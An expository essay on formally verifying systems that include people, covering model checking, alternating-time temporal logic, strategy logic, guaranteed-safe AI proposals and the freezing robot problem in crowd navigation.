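# Rational verification and game-based model checking with human players

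## Verifying a system that people take part in

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system does what its designers require. The proof is about a model of the system and needs an exact statement of the requirement, called the specification. Engineers have used formal verification on computer chips, operating system kernels, railway signalling and air traffic control.

Many of these systems include people. A human controller can override an automatic instruction, and a pedestrian can step out in front of a driverless car. No exact specification of human behaviour exists, so any proof about such a system relies on a description of what the people in it might do. If the description leaves out something people do, the system can fail even though the proof is correct. Rational verification, which checks what holds when every player pursues their own goals sensibly, is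 one way to supply the description. Other ways are older, and some are much more cautious.

### States, runs and model checking

The crossing example involves a driverless car and a pedestrian who reach the same crossing at the same moment. Every second, each either goes or waits. If one goes and the other waits, the one who goes gets across and the encounter ends. If both wait, they face the same choice a second later. If both go, they collide.

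To verify anything about the system, an engineer first turns it into a graph. The nodes are states, each a complete description of the situation at one moment. This example needs only four: undecided, car across, pedestrian across, and crash. The arrows are transitions, which show how one state can follow another. Four arrows leave the undecided state, one for each pair of choices, and the arrow for "both wait" leads back to it. By convention, each of the other states has a single arrow back to itself, so every run (a path through the graph) is infinitely long.

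The specification also needs a formal language. The usual choice is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. An LTL formula is true or false of a single run. It combines the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" (¬) with operators for time:

- X p: p holds in the next state.
- G p: p holds in this state and every later one.
- F p: p holds now or at some later point.
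- p U q: q holds at some point, and p holds at every step until then.

Two formulas express most of what people want from the crossing. "Never a crash" is G ¬crash, and "eventually across" is F across, where *across* is true once either party has crossed. "Never a crash" is a safety property, which means that any violation can be established from some finite opening part of the run. "Eventually across" is a liveness property, and no finite part of a run can refute it, because someone might still cross later. If both parties wait forever, they never crash, so a crossing that nobody uses satisfies a specification that consists only of G ¬crash.

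In the early 1980s, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and independently Joseph Sifakis, developed model checking, a way for a computer to check such formulas without human help. *A Model Checking-based Analysis Framework for Systems Biology Models* (2020) describes two steps, building the finite graph and then exploring its runs exhaustively. For LTL, the program usually translates the negation of the formula into a small automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the formula. It then moves through the automaton and the graph in step, searching for a run that both allow. If it finds one, it reports the run as a counterexample; otherwise, the formula holds on every run.

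Both formulas fail on the crossing graph when both parties are free to do anything. The counterexample to "never a crash" is a single step in which both go. The counterexample to "eventually across" is a path that loops at the undecided state forever.

Model checking is popular as a debugging tool because it produces counterexamples, as *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) points out. Sometimes the fault is in the graph. *Model checking* (2019) separates a modelling phase from a running phase, and lists a modelling error among the things that a failed check can uncover. It is worse when the graph omits something that happens in reality, because the check may then pass and give no counterexample to reveal the omission. Such omissions are the main concern when the graph includes people.

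### Strategies and covered behaviour

The car's designer controls only the car's half of each choice, and does so by supplying a strategy, a rule that picks a player's next action from the history so far. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) defines a strategy as a function from histories to moves. Examples are "go at once", "wait three seconds, then go" and "do whatever the other did a second ago". A strategy may also choose actions at random. Together, a strategy s for the car and a strategy h for the pedestrian determine a single run, or a probability distribution over runs if chance plays a part.

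Now let M be the world model, meaning the mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, people included. Let φ be the specification, and let H be a set of human strategies. Then

**s is safe for H if, for every h in H, M with s and h satisfies φ.**

The set H is the covered behaviour, meaning the human conduct for which the proof holds. Suppose the car's strategy is "go at once" and φ is "never a crash". The car is safe if every strategy in H starts with waiting, but adding a single strategy that starts with going makes the same car, with the same strategy, unsafe.

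A proof for a set H of human strategies also holds for every subset of H, so a larger H gives a stronger guarantee that is harder to prove. The proof is a worst-case guarantee if H contains every strategy the model permits, but it covers only one imagined pedestrian if H contains a single strategy. If no human strategy can meet the proof's assumptions, H is empty and the condition is trivially true, so the proof guarantees nothing.

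A designer with data may prefer a probability distribution μ over strategies, and ask for

**Pr(M with s and h satisfies φ) ≥ 1 − ε, with h drawn from μ.**

Whether ε is small enough depends on how often the situation comes up. If one pedestrian in a thousand goes in the first second, the "go at once" car avoids a crash with probability 0.999 in a single encounter. Over a thousand independent encounters, the probability of avoiding a crash in all of them is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37.

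The main approaches to human behaviour differ in how they specify H or μ. Some admit all physically possible behaviour. Others admit any behaviour that meets a written assumption, for instance that no pedestrian steps out when the car is closer than its braking distance. Engineers who study control rooms and cockpits often start from a description of the operator's task or from recordings of operators at work. Game theorists admit behaviour that serves the person's own goals, exactly or nearly so. Because what serves the pedestrian depends on what the car does, H becomes a function of s, and a change to the car's software changes the human behaviour that the proof has to cover.

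### Guaranteed-safe AI

What H should contain matters more now that some AI researchers have proposed proofs of this kind as the standard for powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed-safe system by three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. ("Safety" here is broader than the logicians' term and covers any important requirement.) Under this definition, the world model must also cover all future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, overapproximate them conservatively. An overapproximation includes every behaviour that reality can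 produce and perhaps some that it cannot, so a proof that holds for all the included behaviours also holds for the real ones.

That demand is hardest to meet when the system includes people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to a general intelligence. They suggest using nondeterminism instead. The world model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, some of them perhaps random, and the verifier must check the specification against every one. This set is equivalent to H. Their formal definition also allows probabilities, because for each state and action the world model returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. In their sketch of a driverless car, they lean towards probabilities and expect models of people to be partly learned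 from data. The sketch adds monitors that check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold, and trigger a backup action when they do not.

They also give a rule for discounting a proof whose model may be wrong. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For example, if a model of people errs with probability at most one in ten thousand each second, a property proved over a thousand seconds holds with probability at least about 90 per cent. A defensible ε for human beings is hard to find, and the rule doesn't include a way to find one.

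*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design, and world models with formal guarantees, among its research directions. The best-known programme in this area is Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It has moved away from its original plan, which included training specialised AI systems to use its tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change to the speed of progress in frontier AI. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, puts verification tools first, makes cybersecurity the initial application, and includes robotics in human environments in a long list of possible later ones. The programme will therefore probably work on world models with few people in them, which are easier, before those with many.

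### Opponents, and players with aims of their own

The largest possible H can naturally be read as a game. Brice illustrates it with an automated hydroelectric dam that must never flood. The dam's controller decides when to release water, and an imaginary opponent decides when it rains and when the grid asks for power. If the controller lets the water stand high, a drought or a request for electricity might still prevent a flood, but the opponent can choose rain. The controller's winning strategy is therefore to release water whenever the level is high. The opponent is only a way of expressing "whatever happens", and alternating-time temporal logic has operators for such claims about what a player can enforce.

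Games like the dam's are zero-sum, meaning that what one player gains, the other loses. Mathematicians have proved that when players in a zero-sum game move one at a time, the most the system can secure against any opponent equals the least to which the opponent can hold it, for practically every payoff rule of interest. This amount is called the value of the game. In the crossing example, both parties choose at the same time, so the two amounts can differ unless the players may randomise.

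Unlike the weather, a pedestrian has goals, such as not being run over. The standard tool for players with their own goals is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of one strategy per player such that no player can gain by changing only their own. If uᵢ is player i's payoff, a list of strategies σ is a Nash equilibrium when uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(σ′) for every player i and every list σ′ that differs from σ only in i's strategy.

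The prisoner's dilemma, the textbook example, shows that an equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for anyone. Two prisoners separately choose to confess or deny. In Brice's version, each serves five years if both confess and one year if both deny. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten years. Both confessing is an equilibrium, because a prisoner who switched to denial alone would serve ten years instead of five. Both denying would be better for the two of them, but it is not an equilibrium, because either could then go free by confessing.

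A game may also have more than one equilibrium. Suppose two people each earn money only if both sign a document. Both signing is an equilibrium, and so is both refusing, since neither gains by signing alone. A property can hold in one equilibrium and fail in another, so a proof that relies on equilibrium behaviour has to state which equilibria it covers. The definition of equilibrium does not specify how players would reach one, and whether real people do so has to be tested by experiment.

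### Payoffs in the crossing example

To treat the crossing as a game of this kind, we need to assign payoffs to the car and the pedestrian. Each cell below lists the car's payoff first.

| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | −100, −100 (crash) | 3, 1 |
| **Car waits** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

In the one-shot version, the two parties choose once, simultaneously. In the version over time, they choose again each second until someone has crossed or they have crashed. A second in which both wait yields a payoff of zero, and the last round determines the payoffs. The game is not zero-sum, because both parties want to avoid the crash and would rather see someone cross than wait forever. They disagree only about who should go first. Game theorists call this pattern Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses.

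The numbers are assumed, but earlier research has used similar set-ups. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024), a paper on verifying games in which players care about expectations as well as outcomes, also models a vehicle and a pedestrian at a crossing as a one-shot game with a payoff table for each. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a real vehicle with people. In their game, the car and the pedestrian each choose slow or fast at every step, and payoffs are measured in seconds lost. The car's controller computed its strategy by assuming that a crash is as bad for each side as losing 100 seconds. Twenty-seven volunteers each made 20 crossings.

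The model fitted the volunteers' behaviour best with a crash penalty of 3 seconds, less than a thirtieth of the figure in the controller. This doesn't measure how much people value their lives, because the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, a safety operator on board could stop it at any moment, and Soni and Fox suspect that their subjects were partly avoiding an invasion of personal space. Still, any set H that a designer computes from payoffs depends on the accuracy of those payoffs, and here the designers' figure was far from the one that described their subjects.

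The operator had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved later told Soni and Fox that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive if there had been no emergency stop.

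## Worst-case guarantees and alternating-time temporal logic

A designer who doesn't trust any figures for what pedestrians want can instead include every strategy the model permits in the covered behaviour H. The designer must then check whether the car has a single strategy that meets the specification against all of them. An LTL formula cannot express this, because it describes one run and doesn't separate the car's choices from the pedestrian's. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) presents a logic that can, called ATL, and an algorithm for checking it.

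### Concurrent game structures

ATL formulas are about concurrent game structures. These are state graphs in which each transition results from a choice by every player. Such a structure consists of:

- a finite set of players and a finite set of states;
- for each state, the basic facts that hold there, such as *crash* or *across*;
- for each player in each state, a list of at least one available move;
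- a transition function δ, which gives the next state for every combination of moves.

We can turn the crossing graph into such a structure just by labeling each of its seven arrows with a move for the car and a move for the pedestrian. If we write the car's move first, δ(undecided, go, wait) is the state "car across". The structure doesn't include payoffs, so whatever we prove about it holds regardless of what the pedestrian wants.

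### What a coalition can enforce

The main operator of ATL is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is a set of players, or coalition:

**⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in state q if the players in A have strategies such that every run from q in which they follow those strategies satisfies ψ.**

Players outside A may do anything the structure allows. So ⟨⟨car⟩⟩ψ is true exactly when the car has a strategy that is safe for the largest possible H.

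Computation tree logic (CTL), an older logic, has two operators of this kind, which Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues describe as "on all paths" and "on some path" in *Rational Verification* (2021). Both are extreme cases of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. If the coalition is empty, nobody commits to anything, so ψ has to hold on all paths. If the coalition includes everybody, the players can steer the system down any path, so ψ only has to hold on one. At the crossing, "never a crash" holds on some paths and fails on others, but that doesn't settle whether the car can prevent a crash by itself.

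Alur and colleagues give the example of engineers checking that no processor in a multiprocessor machine could be permanently blocked from a memory cell. The engineers wrote the requirement in CTL, as "there is always some path on which the processor reads and some path on which it writes". A processor would meet this requirement even if it could get access only when all the others cooperated. The ATL version requires that the processor can get access whatever the others do.

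A coalition may be unable to enforce an outcome that the other players are also unable to prevent. For example, the car cannot enforce "someone is across in the next second" because the pedestrian might make the same choice as the car, and the pedestrian cannot prevent it because the car might make the opposite choice. This cannot happen when players take turns, because then either the coalition can enforce the outcome or the other players can prevent it.

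### The fixed-point algorithm

The algorithm rests on one operation. For a coalition A and a set of states T:

**Pre(A, T) is the set of states in which the players in A can choose moves that put the next state in T, whatever moves the others choose.**

The algorithm for finding the states where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(p U q) holds starts with T as the set of states where q holds. It adds every state that satisfies p and lies in Pre(A, T), then repeats this with the enlarged T until a round adds nothing. After n rounds, T contains the states from which the coalition can reach q within n steps.

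For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G p the process runs in reverse. It starts with T as the set of all states where p holds, and repeatedly removes states that are not in Pre(A, T), since from those the coalition cannot be sure of staying in T. Both loops stop because there are finitely many states. The final set is a fixed point, meaning another round leaves it unchanged. It also gives the coalition a strategy, which is to play in each state the move that qualified that state for T.

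The calculation for ⟨⟨car⟩⟩G ¬crash starts with the set of all states except the crash. If the car waits in the undecided state, the next state is either "undecided" or "pedestrian across", and both are in the set. The two "across" states lead only to themselves. No state drops out of the set, so the car can enforce "never a crash" by waiting every time.

ATL allows only one temporal operator after each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, so we reword "never a crash and eventually across" as ¬crash U across. The two have the same meaning in this graph because no crash can follow once someone is across. Splitting the property into ⟨⟨car⟩⟩G ¬crash and ⟨⟨car⟩⟩F across wouldn't work, since the car might need a different strategy for each half. The starting set is the two "across" states. From the undecided state, going leads to a crash if the pedestrian also goes, and waiting leads back to "undecided" if the pedestrian also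 waits. Neither move guarantees a next state in the set, so the first round adds no states and the car cannot enforce the property.

For the coalition of car and pedestrian, the first round does add the undecided state, because the two can agree that the car goes and the pedestrian waits. Together they can enforce both halves of the specification.

The car cannot guarantee its goal on its own, because a pedestrian could wait as long as the car waits and step out the second it goes. Few people would do that, but a worst-case analysis has to include those who would, which is how the freezing robot problem arises.

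Strategies in ATL are deterministic, and the result changes if the car may choose at random. Zhang and Pang (2010), in *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations*, use a probabilistic version of the logic, in which a coalition enforces ψ with at least a given probability. Suppose that each second the car goes with probability 0.001. A pedestrian who steps out, at whatever moment, then meets a moving car with probability 0.001. If the pedestrian never steps out, the car eventually gets across. So whatever the pedestrian does, the probability that someone gets across without a crash is at least 0.999. Making the car less likely to go each second raises this guarantee, but never to 1, because the pedestrian might step out just as the car goes. Zhang and Pang give a small game with the same pattern. I would not call this a solution for real roads, because the car waits nearly 17 minutes on average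 if the pedestrian never moves, and the calculation assumes that the pedestrian cannot see the car start before deciding.

### Computing time and tools

Checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to m · ℓ, where m is the number of transitions and ℓ the length of the formula. A player who can enforce an ATL property can do so with a strategy that depends only on the current state.

The extended logic ATL\* allows any LTL formula after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, including G ¬crash ∧ F across unchanged. Alur and colleagues proved that model checking for ATL\* is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time grows as an exponential of an exponential in the length of the formula. For formulas of bounded length, the time is still polynomial in the size of the structure. Strategies may now need memory, but a finite amount is always enough.

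Linear time can still be slow, because m can be enormous. With one car and twenty pedestrians, each free to go or wait, a single state has 2²¹ outgoing transitions, or about two million. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby point out in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* that the polynomial bound applies only when the full transition table is written out. They proved that the problem for structures described compactly by formulas is complete for Δ₃ᴾ, a class that most computer scientists believe lies well beyond polynomial time.

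The first tool for the whole of ATL\* dates from October 2025. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) translates the temporal formula into an automaton, combines it with the game structure, and solves the result as a game between the coalition and everyone else. The paper compares the tool with an older one, built for a richer logic, on a scheduling problem in which processes compete for a shared resource. The older tool was slightly faster with two processes, but with six, a model of only 257 states, it took almost 17 hours (60,851 seconds) and the new tool took 21.4 seconds. The problem becomes much easier in practice when every run ends after a fixed number of steps, and the new tool then handled more than three million states in under an hour and a half.

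A one-second clock is also a crude way to describe traffic. *On-The-Fly Symbolic Algorithm for Timed ATL with Abstractions* (Jensen, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for a version of ATL designed for real-time systems. The method, built into the model checker UPPAAL, ran almost a hundred times faster than the naive one. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) extends what the logic can express, and *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) combines neural and symbolic methods to search for strategies.

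### When the car cannot see everything

So far we have assumed that the car knows the exact state. A real car may not know whether there is a child behind a parked van, and its strategy must then make the same choice in situations that look the same to it. The pedestrian's knowledge doesn't matter here, because ⟨⟨car⟩⟩ψ requires the car's strategy to guarantee ψ against every sequence of pedestrian choices, including those the pedestrian could only make by a lucky guess.

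The algorithm fails when information is hidden. Suppose the car reaches a fork where one branch is blocked, and its sensors cannot tell which. Pre includes both possible states because in each one the car can take the open branch, but no single choice works in both. *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015) makes the general point that the usual fixed-point calculation describes a different kind of ability when information is imperfect.

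How much harder the problem gets depends on the players' memory and on how many of them cooperate. If several players with different partial views cooperate and remember everything they have seen, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every structure and formula. For coalitions of one player, Alur and colleagues showed that an algorithm exists but may need exponential time. Restricting players to strategies without memory also makes the problem decidable, because a finite structure has only finitely many such strategies.

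Verifiers can also use bounds instead of an exact answer. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) proposes lower and upper approximations that a fixed-point calculation can compute. The coalition has the ability if the lower approximation holds and lacks it if the upper one fails. If the upper one holds but the lower one fails, the check is inconclusive. Only the lower bound is useful for a safety case.

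### Strategy logic

ATL cannot express a Nash equilibrium. A formula stating that the car gains nothing by switching strategies has to hold the pedestrian's strategy fixed while varying the car's, and ATL has no variables for strategies. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman developed strategy logic, which has these variables.

Suppose each player has a temporal formula as a goal, γ for the car and η for the pedestrian, and cares only about whether the run satisfies it. Write γ(x, y) for "the run that strategies x and y produce satisfies γ". Then "some Nash equilibrium satisfies φ" becomes:

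**∃x ∃y [ ∀x′ (γ(x′, y) → γ(x, y)) ∧ ∀y′ (η(x, y′) → η(x, y)) ∧ φ(x, y) ]**

The first condition inside the brackets means that if some replacement for x would achieve the car's goal, x already achieves it. The next condition is the same requirement for the pedestrian.

This expressive power makes checking full strategy logic non-elementary, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time. The fragment SL[1G] is no harder to check than ATL\* in the worst case, but it allows only one goal at a time, and the equilibrium formula compares several. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) notes that the problem drops to PSPACE-complete for memoryless strategies on models written out in full, even when the logic includes statements about what players know. The exact complexity for compactly described models is still under study. Hidden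 information also complicates strategy logic, and *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (2025) formally links this setting to hyperproperties, which are properties of several runs taken together.

### Why the guarantee carries over

The main attraction of a worst-case proof is that it still holds if the model allows people too many moves. Let M be the model, and let R be a structure that describes reality exactly. Suppose that both have the same states with the same facts, and that the car has the same moves in both. Suppose also that every move a person has in R is available in M and leads to the same next state. M may contain other human moves that no real person would make.

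**If ⟨⟨car⟩⟩ψ is true in M at state q, it is true in R at q.**

To prove this, take a strategy s with which the car enforces ψ in M. The car can follow s in R, because it has the same moves there. Now consider any run of R from q in which it does so. Each step results from the move that s prescribes and some human move available in R. That human move is available in M too, with the same result, so the entire run is also a run of M in which the car follows s. All such runs satisfy ψ, and therefore this one does. ∎

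The argument holds for any ψ, so it covers liveness as well as safety. It also does not depend on why people act as they do, so the pedestrian may be drunk, distracted or malicious. It restates the subset rule for H in a form that an engineer can check one state and one action at a time.

A real street has more than four states. Alternating simulation, a relation between two game structures, extends the argument to models that merge many real situations into one state. Roughly, for every move the car has in the model, it must have a real move such that whatever people then do in reality matches something they could have done in the model. According to Zhang and Pang, Alur and colleagues proved in 1998 that this relation preserves formulas about what one fixed coalition can enforce, provided that "not" applies only to basic facts.

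A negative result does not carry over from M to real pedestrians. In M the car cannot enforce a safe crossing, but it could if real pedestrians always waited. Results about what the car and pedestrian can achieve together may not carry over either, because their joint plan might use a human action that exists only in the model. De Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, in *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*, observe that traditional abstractions can prove winning strategies for only one of the players. They address this by using models with a third truth value. Equilibrium claims need separate treatment, since extra actions in the model can change which strategies are in equilibrium.

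For the car's own moves, by contrast, the model can safely leave some out but must not invent any. Suppose the model gives the car an extra option, "do the opposite of what the pedestrian does in this same second". The undecided state still has the same four successors, so the set of possible runs is unchanged, but the car can now enforce a safe crossing at once. Alur and colleagues describe two structures with identical runs that differ in just this way, depending on whether one player can react to the other within a single step. Because the runs are identical, comparing the model with recordings of real encounters would not expose the mistake, so the designer has to know how quickly the car can really respond.

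### Actions missing from the model

Everything above depends on M containing all the human moves in R. In the crossing model, a pedestrian can only go or wait, so the car can avoid a crash by waiting. Real pedestrians can also walk into a stationary car. If we add that move and count the result as a crash, waiting is no longer safe in the undecided state, where going was already unsafe. The algorithm therefore removes that state in its first round, and the car can no longer enforce "never a crash".

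The same limit applies to a security example that Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli use to demonstrate their tool. Two automated defenders with a shared budget protect five servers against one attacker, who can scan a server, exploit a weakness, escalate privileges or do nothing. The tool found the smallest budget with which the defenders can ensure that no server remains compromised after ten steps. It was 10, 12 or 14 units, depending on the rule the defenders use to turn observations into suspicion. The guarantee holds for every sequence of the attacker's four actions, but it doesn't cover actions outside the model, such as phoning an employee to ask for the password.

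## When worst-case assumptions stop the system from acting

Adding possible human moves to the world model makes a worst-case guarantee stronger, but fewer strategies, if any, can provide it. At the crossing, the car could be sure of avoiding a crash only by waiting forever.

Roboticists call the practical version the freezing robot problem. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes it in robots that plan a path through a crowd. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner finds every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. People walk through the same crowds without much trouble. One explanation is that the planner is too uncertain about where each person will go. The other is that it ignores how people make room for each other, in which case removing the uncertainty would not help.

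### How one pedestrian fills a corridor

A pedestrian's reachable set is the set of all places the pedestrian could be after a given time. Suppose the robot's centre can move anywhere across a 4-metre-wide corridor and must stay at least 0.5 metres from the centre of a pedestrian, who can walk at up to 1.75 metres per second. Both of those limits come from simulations by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HiCrowd*. After t seconds, the robot has to avoid a disc around the pedestrian's starting point with radius

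**r(t) = 0.5 + 1.75t metres.**

If the pedestrian starts in the middle of the corridor, the disc touches both walls when r(t) = 2, after 0.86 seconds. If the pedestrian starts against one wall, the disc reaches the other after 2 seconds. For a pedestrian who never exceeds 0.9 metres per second, these times are 1.7 and 3.9 seconds. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and first sees the pedestrian 5 metres ahead needs 5 seconds to draw level, so no path past the pedestrian is safe in the worst case. Standing still isn't safe either, because the disc reaches the robot's starting position after 2.6 seconds. A designer can avoid this last result by counting only contact while the robot is moving.

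Most crowd planners use probabilities instead of worst cases, but their predictions also become more uncertain the further ahead they look. A common predictor assumes that people keep a constant velocity, apart from small random accelerations. The spread of the predicted position then grows roughly as time to the power of 1.5, so looking three times as far ahead makes it about five times as wide. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls this an uncertainty explosion. Many researchers have tried to limit this growth with better models of how individuals move, and Trautman accepts that this works when the crowd is sparse.

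### Why perfect prediction is not enough

Trautman's argument about dense crowds first assumes that the planner's predictions are perfect. Let c(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ) be the cost of robot path f_R when n people follow paths f₁ to fₙ, defined as the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. A planner normally minimises the expected value of c over its predictions. With perfect predictions, it minimises c itself. But each extra person occupies more of the floor, so the cost of the best remaining path rises with n until no free path is left. On average, a planner that must choose a path under uncertainty does no better than one with perfect predictions.

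Four people walking abreast, with their centres a metre apart, are enough to block the 4-metre corridor, because each rules out a strip one metre wide. In reality, the four would move aside for someone coming the other way, and Trautman's thesis includes recorded tracks of pedestrians doing so. The "perfect" predictions only give the paths people would take if they ignored the robot. In a trial in a dining hall, a robot that didn't expect anyone to make room swung so wide that it hit a wall.

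One remedy is to predict what people will do given each path the robot might take. Trautman rejects the version in which everyone gives way to whatever path the robot picks, because it would produce an aggressive and possibly dangerous robot. The proposal is instead to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and predict all the paths jointly:

**p(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ | z) = (1/Z) · ψ(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ) · p(f_R | z) · p(f₁ | z) ⋯ p(fₙ | z)**

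Here z is the observations so far, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each separate p is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole paths, with parameters learned from recorded movement. The factor ψ makes near-collisions unlikely. It has a term 1 − α·exp(−d²/2h²) for every pair of agents at every future moment, where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. With α = 0.99, the term is 0.01 if the two are in the same place, 0.40 at distance h and 0.99 at distance 3h.

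The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of its own path, observes the crowd again and repeats. If someone doesn't give way, the new observations gradually outweigh the expectation that they will.

The joint model treats the robot and the crowd much like a coalition in alternating-time temporal logic. It plans everyone's path together, giving more weight to paths that people are likely to take. Because it assumes that everyone cooperates, it gives no worst-case guarantee. Its safety depends on how often people do cooperate, and measuring that requires an experiment.

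### The dining hall experiment

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) tested the idea in a university dining hall at lunchtime. The robot had to travel 6 metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, and the planner received the positions of the five most likely to collide with the robot. The team completed 488 runs over about three months.

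The study compared two versions of the joint model with a planner that predicts each person separately. The fuller version also modelled the different places a diner might be heading for. A fourth planner, called reactive, drove straight towards the goal at the highest speed it estimated to be safe, and slowed or stopped when a collision looked likely. Human operators also drove the robot by remote control.

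A team member stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. These runs counted as unsafe, so the figures below are rates of emergency stops, not of contact.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate predictions | 126 | 63% |
| Joint model, one goal per person | 89 | 28% |
| Joint model, several possible goals | 108 | 19% |

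The comparison somewhat overstates the joint model's advantage, because the planner with separate predictions happened to face denser crowds. Based on the published counts for each density band, about 48 per cent of that planner's runs would have been unsafe if it had faced the same mix of crowds as the fuller joint model. That is still two and a half times the joint model's 19 per cent.

Trautman and colleagues explain that the robot that expected no cooperation did worse because it tended to creep along the walls, where it could not steer precisely enough. Above 0.8 people per square metre, when diners stood almost shoulder to shoulder, all these planners failed consistently.

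The fuller joint model was nearly as fast as the human operators at most densities. The reactive planner had no unsafe runs, by design, but it completed no runs at an average density above 0.55 people per square metre. Above that density, it stopped and waited for the crowd to thin out.

A member of the team had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved, and signs at the doors warned of a robot. The experiment is good evidence that a robot gets through a crowd better when it plans for people to cooperate, but it does not show that such a robot is safe, because about one run in five ended in an emergency stop.

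### When no strategy is safe

A robot that freezes still has a safe action, if contact with a stationary robot doesn't count as a collision. In some systems, worst-case assumptions about people leave no safe action at all. *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) discusses the simplest way to model an operator formally, which is to allow every input that the controls accept. The paper points out that an aircraft pilot can always cause a crash. The claim "the automation can prevent a crash whatever the pilot does" is then false for every design that leaves the pilot in control, so checking it cannot distinguish a good cockpit from a bad one. The paper adds that the failures found this way may involve sequences of actions that no operator would ever perform, and that the analysis reveals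 little about what the operator was trying to do.

The same thing can happen to goals: a drone operator who may withhold approval forever can block any mission that needs it.

In Brice's example, a driverless car must above all avoid killing anyone and should, if possible, reach its destination. If every other driver might be conspiring to murder the passenger, the best strategy is to leave the car locked in the garage, which is safe but useless. Brice uses the example to argue that some verification should treat other people as players with aims of their own.

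For a hospital lift, however, Brice keeps the worst-case requirement. The lift must eventually reach every requested floor, even if a mischievous child keeps pressing the button for the first floor. The child's behaviour is quite likely and a good controller can cope with it, unlike the drivers' conspiracy, which is extremely unlikely and would defeat any controller on the road. Worst-case reasoning treats both cases alike, so the designer has to decide which to include in the model.

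### Stopping as an answer

A defender of worst-case methods can reply that a robot should stop when it sees no safe way forward, and sometimes this is clearly right. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes simulations of a robot carrying out missions in a factory where people walk about. With 10 pedestrians, the robot kept about a metre away from everyone and hit nobody. With more than about 20, its local planner could find no route that stayed outside people's 1.2-metre personal zone, so the robot passed closer to people to keep moving. With 50, it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run. A robot should usually accept a delay rather than break its own safety rule.

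But a planner may have to stop even when the situation doesn't require it. In the dining hall, people with remote controls got the same robot through crowds in which it stood still under the reactive planner. They found paths that the planner missed, though their safety record proves little, since by definition nobody could emergency-stop a human operator's run.

Stopping can also be dangerous. In the crossing example, waiting is safe only because the model has no traffic behind the car. If it included a driver behind who may fail to brake, waiting could also cause a crash. This is a serious possibility on a motorway, and a verifier that defines "stopped" as safe will miss it. The evidence from crowds is milder. Trautman and colleagues noticed that people cannot tell whether a motionless robot is switched off or waiting for them, and found it useful for a blocked robot to keep turning on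 the spot in search of a way through. Trautman warns in his thesis that highly evasive paths can be worse than inefficient, and the collision with the wall is an example. A fair worst-case analysis has to count the harm from stopping and swerving as well as from going ahead.

### Better models and replanning

Another reply is that the model is at fault, because the corridor calculation made the robot commit to its entire path in advance, without observing the pedestrian again. A strategy in a game can respond to each of the pedestrian's moves, so the robot only needs to be sure that it can still stop in time.

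The dining hall robot moved at up to 0.3 metres per second and could stop within half a second. In that time a pedestrian covers at most 0.88 metres and the robot, braking steadily, covers about 0.08 metres. With the 0.5-metre margin, the robot may keep moving as long as nobody is within about 1.45 metres. This rule still covers the worst case, a pedestrian heading straight for the robot at full speed, but it no longer closes the corridor 2 seconds ahead.

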